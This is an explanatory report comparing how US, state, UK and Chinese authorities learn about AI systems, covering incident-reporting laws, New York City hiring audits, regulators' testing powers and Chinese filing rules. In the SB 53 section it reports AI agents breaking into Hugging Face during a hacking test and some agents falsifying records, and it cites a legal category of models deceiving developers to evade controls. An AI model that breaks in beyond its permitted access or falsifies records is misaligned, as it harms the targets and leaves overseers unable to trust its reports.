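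Federal testing of closed models also depends on consent. CAISI's predecessor signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 for access to major models before and after release. The centre can't demand a model or stop a launch, although it can test any open-weight model without the developer's consent. Its name may have changed. A press release on the October guidance from the US signals intelligence agency, NSA (2026), refers to NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

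### Incident reports in California and New York

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish how they manage catastrophic risks and send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of the risks from models they use internally. This gives California some information about unreleased models, but only from the developers' own accounts.

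Developers also have to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law recognises four kinds:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk causes harm, where catastrophic means roughly more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident;
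- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

Goyal and colleagues point out that the break-in at Hugging Face did not trigger the duty. Nobody was hurt, which rules out the first and third kinds, and the damage was far less than $1 billion. The fourth kind is the closest match, because some of the agents falsified records. A lawyer could argue that OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking and not to provoke deception, but would still have to show that the deception made a catastrophe materially more likely.

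The federal definition would cover the incident, but nobody is required to follow it, and the threshold in California's binding law is too high. The state could fix this by adopting wording similar to the federal definition, including near misses. As the law stands, the first annual summary of incident reports, which the Office of Emergency Services can publish from January 2027, may contain very little. The reports themselves are exempt from public records requests.

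New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Negotiations brought its text close to California's, but developers will have only 72 hours to report an incident. The law also creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator. The office may be more useful than the shorter deadline, because permanent staff can learn to ask better questions, and the deadline doesn't apply to incidents below the reporting threshold.

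Neither law lets a state search a model's training data. Another California law, AB 2013, has required developers since January 2026 to publish a summary of the data used to develop their generative systems. As with the EU's summaries, an author can't use it to check whether a particular book was included.

### Will the state laws survive?

President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal state laws, but Congress can override them. A House draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would block state laws on AI development for three years and leave states free to regulate how people use AI, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026). The draft would probably block SB 53 and the RAISE Act, because they regulate developers, but it would probably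 leave New York City's law on hiring software in place.

Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner want a stronger federal regulator instead. Their bill, introduced on 24 September 2026, would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to evaluate risks and set enforceable standards. Fines could reach $250,000 per violation per day, so a four-day violation could cost as much as SB 53's $1 million maximum for a single violation. Mills reported on 8 October that the Senate had not scheduled a committee vote. The bill has very little time to pass, because bills expire with the current Congress in early January 2027.

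### How New York City's hiring audits disappeared from view

New York City's Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of CV-screening software, has been in force longer than any of these. Since July 2023, employers that use such software for jobs in the city have had to post on their website the results of an audit done within the past year. They also have to tell applicants about the software at least ten working days before using it.

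The main published figure is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. If the software selects 300 of 500 men and 130 of 250 women, the rates are 60% and 52%, and the ratio for women is 0.52 / 0.60, or about 0.87. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the software, though it might then face a discrimination lawsuit.

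The figure may not describe the employer that publishes it, because city rules allow several employers to rely on one audit of their pooled data. An employer whose own ratio is 0.6 could publish a pooled ratio of 0.87.

Few employers published anything. For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators look through the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. They found no audit report for more than 95% of the employers, but the study could not establish that any particular employer had broken the law.

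An employer without a report might not use such software at all. It might use software but consider itself exempt, because the city's rules cover only tools whose output replaces human judgement or outweighs every other factor. Or it might be breaking the law. Outsiders can't tell these cases apart, and the employer is the first to decide whether the law applies. The researchers called this "null compliance".

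The 18 reports are consistent with very different rates of compliance, depending on how many of the 391 employers used software that the law covers:

| Share of employers using covered software | Employers that owed a report | Share of those that published one |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | About 20 | 92% |
| 20% | About 78 | 23% |
| 50% | About 196 | 9% |

The city had no list of employers that used the software, so nobody could tell which row was closest to the truth. A duty to publish audits was of little use without a way to know what was deployed.

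New York City relied largely on complaints to enforce the law, although few applicants could know that software had rejected them. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported that the responsible department had received two complaints in two years. The auditors made test calls about the law to the city's helpline, and three quarters of them never reached the department. The department had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies it checked, while the auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

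The 17 cases are only potential violations, but the difference suggests that the department missed most of what a closer look would have found. A simple requirement that every large employer state each year whether it uses screening software and, if it claims an exemption, why, would help more than stricter audits. Inspectors could then draw conclusions from a missing report and check a random sample of the answers. A false statement would also be much easier to punish than silence.

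### Agreement and compulsion in the United Kingdom

The UK's AI Security Institute, part of the government's technology department, tests leading models with their developers' permission, and it tested Claude Mythos 5.2 this way before release. It has no power to demand access to a model, and a developer could stop cooperating at any time.

Under the Online Safety Act 2023, Ofcom can demand information from social networks, search engines and pornography sites, appoint an expert to write a report at the company's expense, and enter premises. It can also make a company run a test of an algorithm while officials watch remotely, which is close to a power that Cohen and colleagues wanted for US agencies. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher, and managers can face prosecution if the company withholds information.

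The Grok case exposed a gap in these powers. Ofcom could investigate images that Grok posted on X, but it said in February 2026 that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images in Grok's separate app, because of how the Act treated chatbots. That month, the government promised to extend the Act's rules on illegal content to all chatbots.

The data protection authority, long known as the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has a broader remit because most AI systems handle personal data. It can demand documents, inspect premises and watch a company process data, and can fine it up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover. Companies must also report most personal data breaches to it within 72 hours. They would usually not have to report a failure that exposes no personal data, such as an agent filing false forms.

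In 2024 the ICO published the results of voluntary audits of companies that develop or supply AI recruitment tools. Some tools let recruiters filter out applicants with certain protected characteristics, and some guessed applicants' gender or ethnicity from their names. The auditors made nearly 300 recommendations, and the companies accepted almost all of them. The published report does not link its findings to named companies, so applicants can't learn which tools were at fault. But the audits revealed how the software worked, which New York's ratios don't, because they only show whom it selected.

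Outside researchers may later get better access to platforms' data. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows ministers to set up a research scheme similar to the EU's, but they must first write the detailed rules.

A dedicated AI law could give the AI Security Institute a right to inspect AI models. A parliamentary committee called for such a bill in September 2026, but Prime Minister Andy Burnham has indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Those principles could take years to agree, and they would not by themselves give any British regulator the power to inspect a model.

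### What Chinese companies have to file

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, has kept a register of algorithms since 2022. Companies have to file recommendation algorithms that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Since August 2023, they have also needed a security assessment before offering the public a generative AI service that could do the same.

A typical application for a generative service gives the regulator the security assessment, the rules that staff followed to label training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. Officials can also try the service before approving it. If they later ask, the provider has to explain the sources, size and types of its training data and how its algorithm works.

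A technical standard from February 2024, which a national standard with similar tests has since replaced, shows what the assessment measures:

| What the assessor checks | Sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by a person | At least 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Answers to test questions | At least 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | At least 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
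| Questions the model should answer | At least 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

These samples are large enough to measure common faults but far too small to find rare ones. A service can pass with 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000. The last row is a sensible addition because a model that refused nearly everything could otherwise pass the refusal test.

Providers can carry out the assessment themselves or hire someone else to do it. The assessment covers 31 categories of risk, including discrimination and privacy violations, but the first group concerns "core socialist values", such as not undermining state power. Much of what officials learn is therefore about political speech. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with Communist Party talking points more often in Chinese than in English, which these rules may partly explain.

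Chinese authorities can also follow use closely. The law requires network operators to keep logs for at least six months and verify users' identities, so officials can connect a request with a person. Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated content and embed hidden data that identifies the provider. Logs tied to real names make possible the political surveillance that Stein and Dunlop warned about, and no independent body decides which searches officials may run.

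The public can see which services have registered, along with each one's company, region and filing date. The official list had 302 generative services at the end of 2024 and has grown since. The separate register of algorithms briefly describes what each one does. The regulator doesn't publish the assessments or the test results, so outsiders can't tell whether a service passed easily or barely. A foreign researcher can learn far more about an open-weight model such as GLM-5.3 by downloading it than by reading the register.

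Systems that a company uses only internally don't need to go through the generative AI procedure. An employer's own CV-screening agent would probably not appear on the list, just as it would be missing from the EU's database.

Since November 2025, China has required companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents within four hours, and operators of critical infrastructure to do so within one. Providers of generative AI must also report illegal content and users' illegal activity. A break-in by an AI agent would probably count as a cybersecurity incident if it did enough damage, but a screening tool that rejects too many women would not. The authorities don't publish a database of these reports that outsiders could search for patterns.

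| Task | Country | What authorities can see, and from when | Use by early December 2026 | What stays out of sight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Know what is deployed | US | Federal agencies' own systems | More than 3,600 uses listed for 2025 | Most private use |
| | UK | Central government tools, compulsory since 2024 | 133 records in summer 2026 | Most private use; tools outside the standard |
| | China | Algorithms since 2022 and generative services since 2023, if they could sway the public | 302 generative services listed by the end of 2024, more since | Companies' internal systems |
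| See how it is used | US | Answers to FTC orders | Orders on companion chatbots to seven companies in 2025 | Regular usage statistics |
| | UK | Data that Ofcom or the ICO demands within its field | Ofcom's investigation of Grok on X | Regular usage statistics |
| | China | Logs, kept for at least six months | Not public | Nearly everything, for outsiders |
| Test its behaviour | US | Closed models by agreement; open-weight models freely | CAISI's tests of Chinese open-weight models | Closed models whose developers refuse |
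| | UK | Models by agreement; algorithms under the Online Safety Act by order | Test of Claude Mythos 5.2 before release | Models whose developers refuse, outside Ofcom's field |
| | China | Generative services before launch, since 2023 | Approval of the listed services | Test results, for outsiders |
| Inspect the model | US | Documents and testimony, through the FTC; risk summaries in California, since January 2026 | Demands to Anthropic and OpenAI | Weights, unless the developer agrees |
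| | UK | Systems that process personal data, through the ICO | Voluntary audits of recruitment tools, published in 2024 | Models that raise no question within a regulator's field |
| | China | Explanations of how an algorithm works, on request | Not public | How deeply officials examine models |
| Trace the training data | US | Public summaries in California, since January 2026 | Published summaries | Individual books, photos and records |
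| | UK | Personal data, through the ICO | Recruitment audits covered data used in development | Most data that isn't personal |
| | China | Sources, size, types and labelling rules, since 2023 | Sample checks in security assessments | The data itself, for outsiders |
| Learn of incidents | US | Critical incidents in California, since January 2026, and in New York, from January 2027 | Anthropic's own report of the visa applications | Serious incidents below the state thresholds; near misses that companies don't volunteer |
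| | UK | Personal data breaches, within 72 hours | Routine reports to the ICO | Most AI failures without a data breach |
| | China | Serious cybersecurity incidents, within four hours, since November 2025 | Not public | Discrimination and other harm without a security breach |
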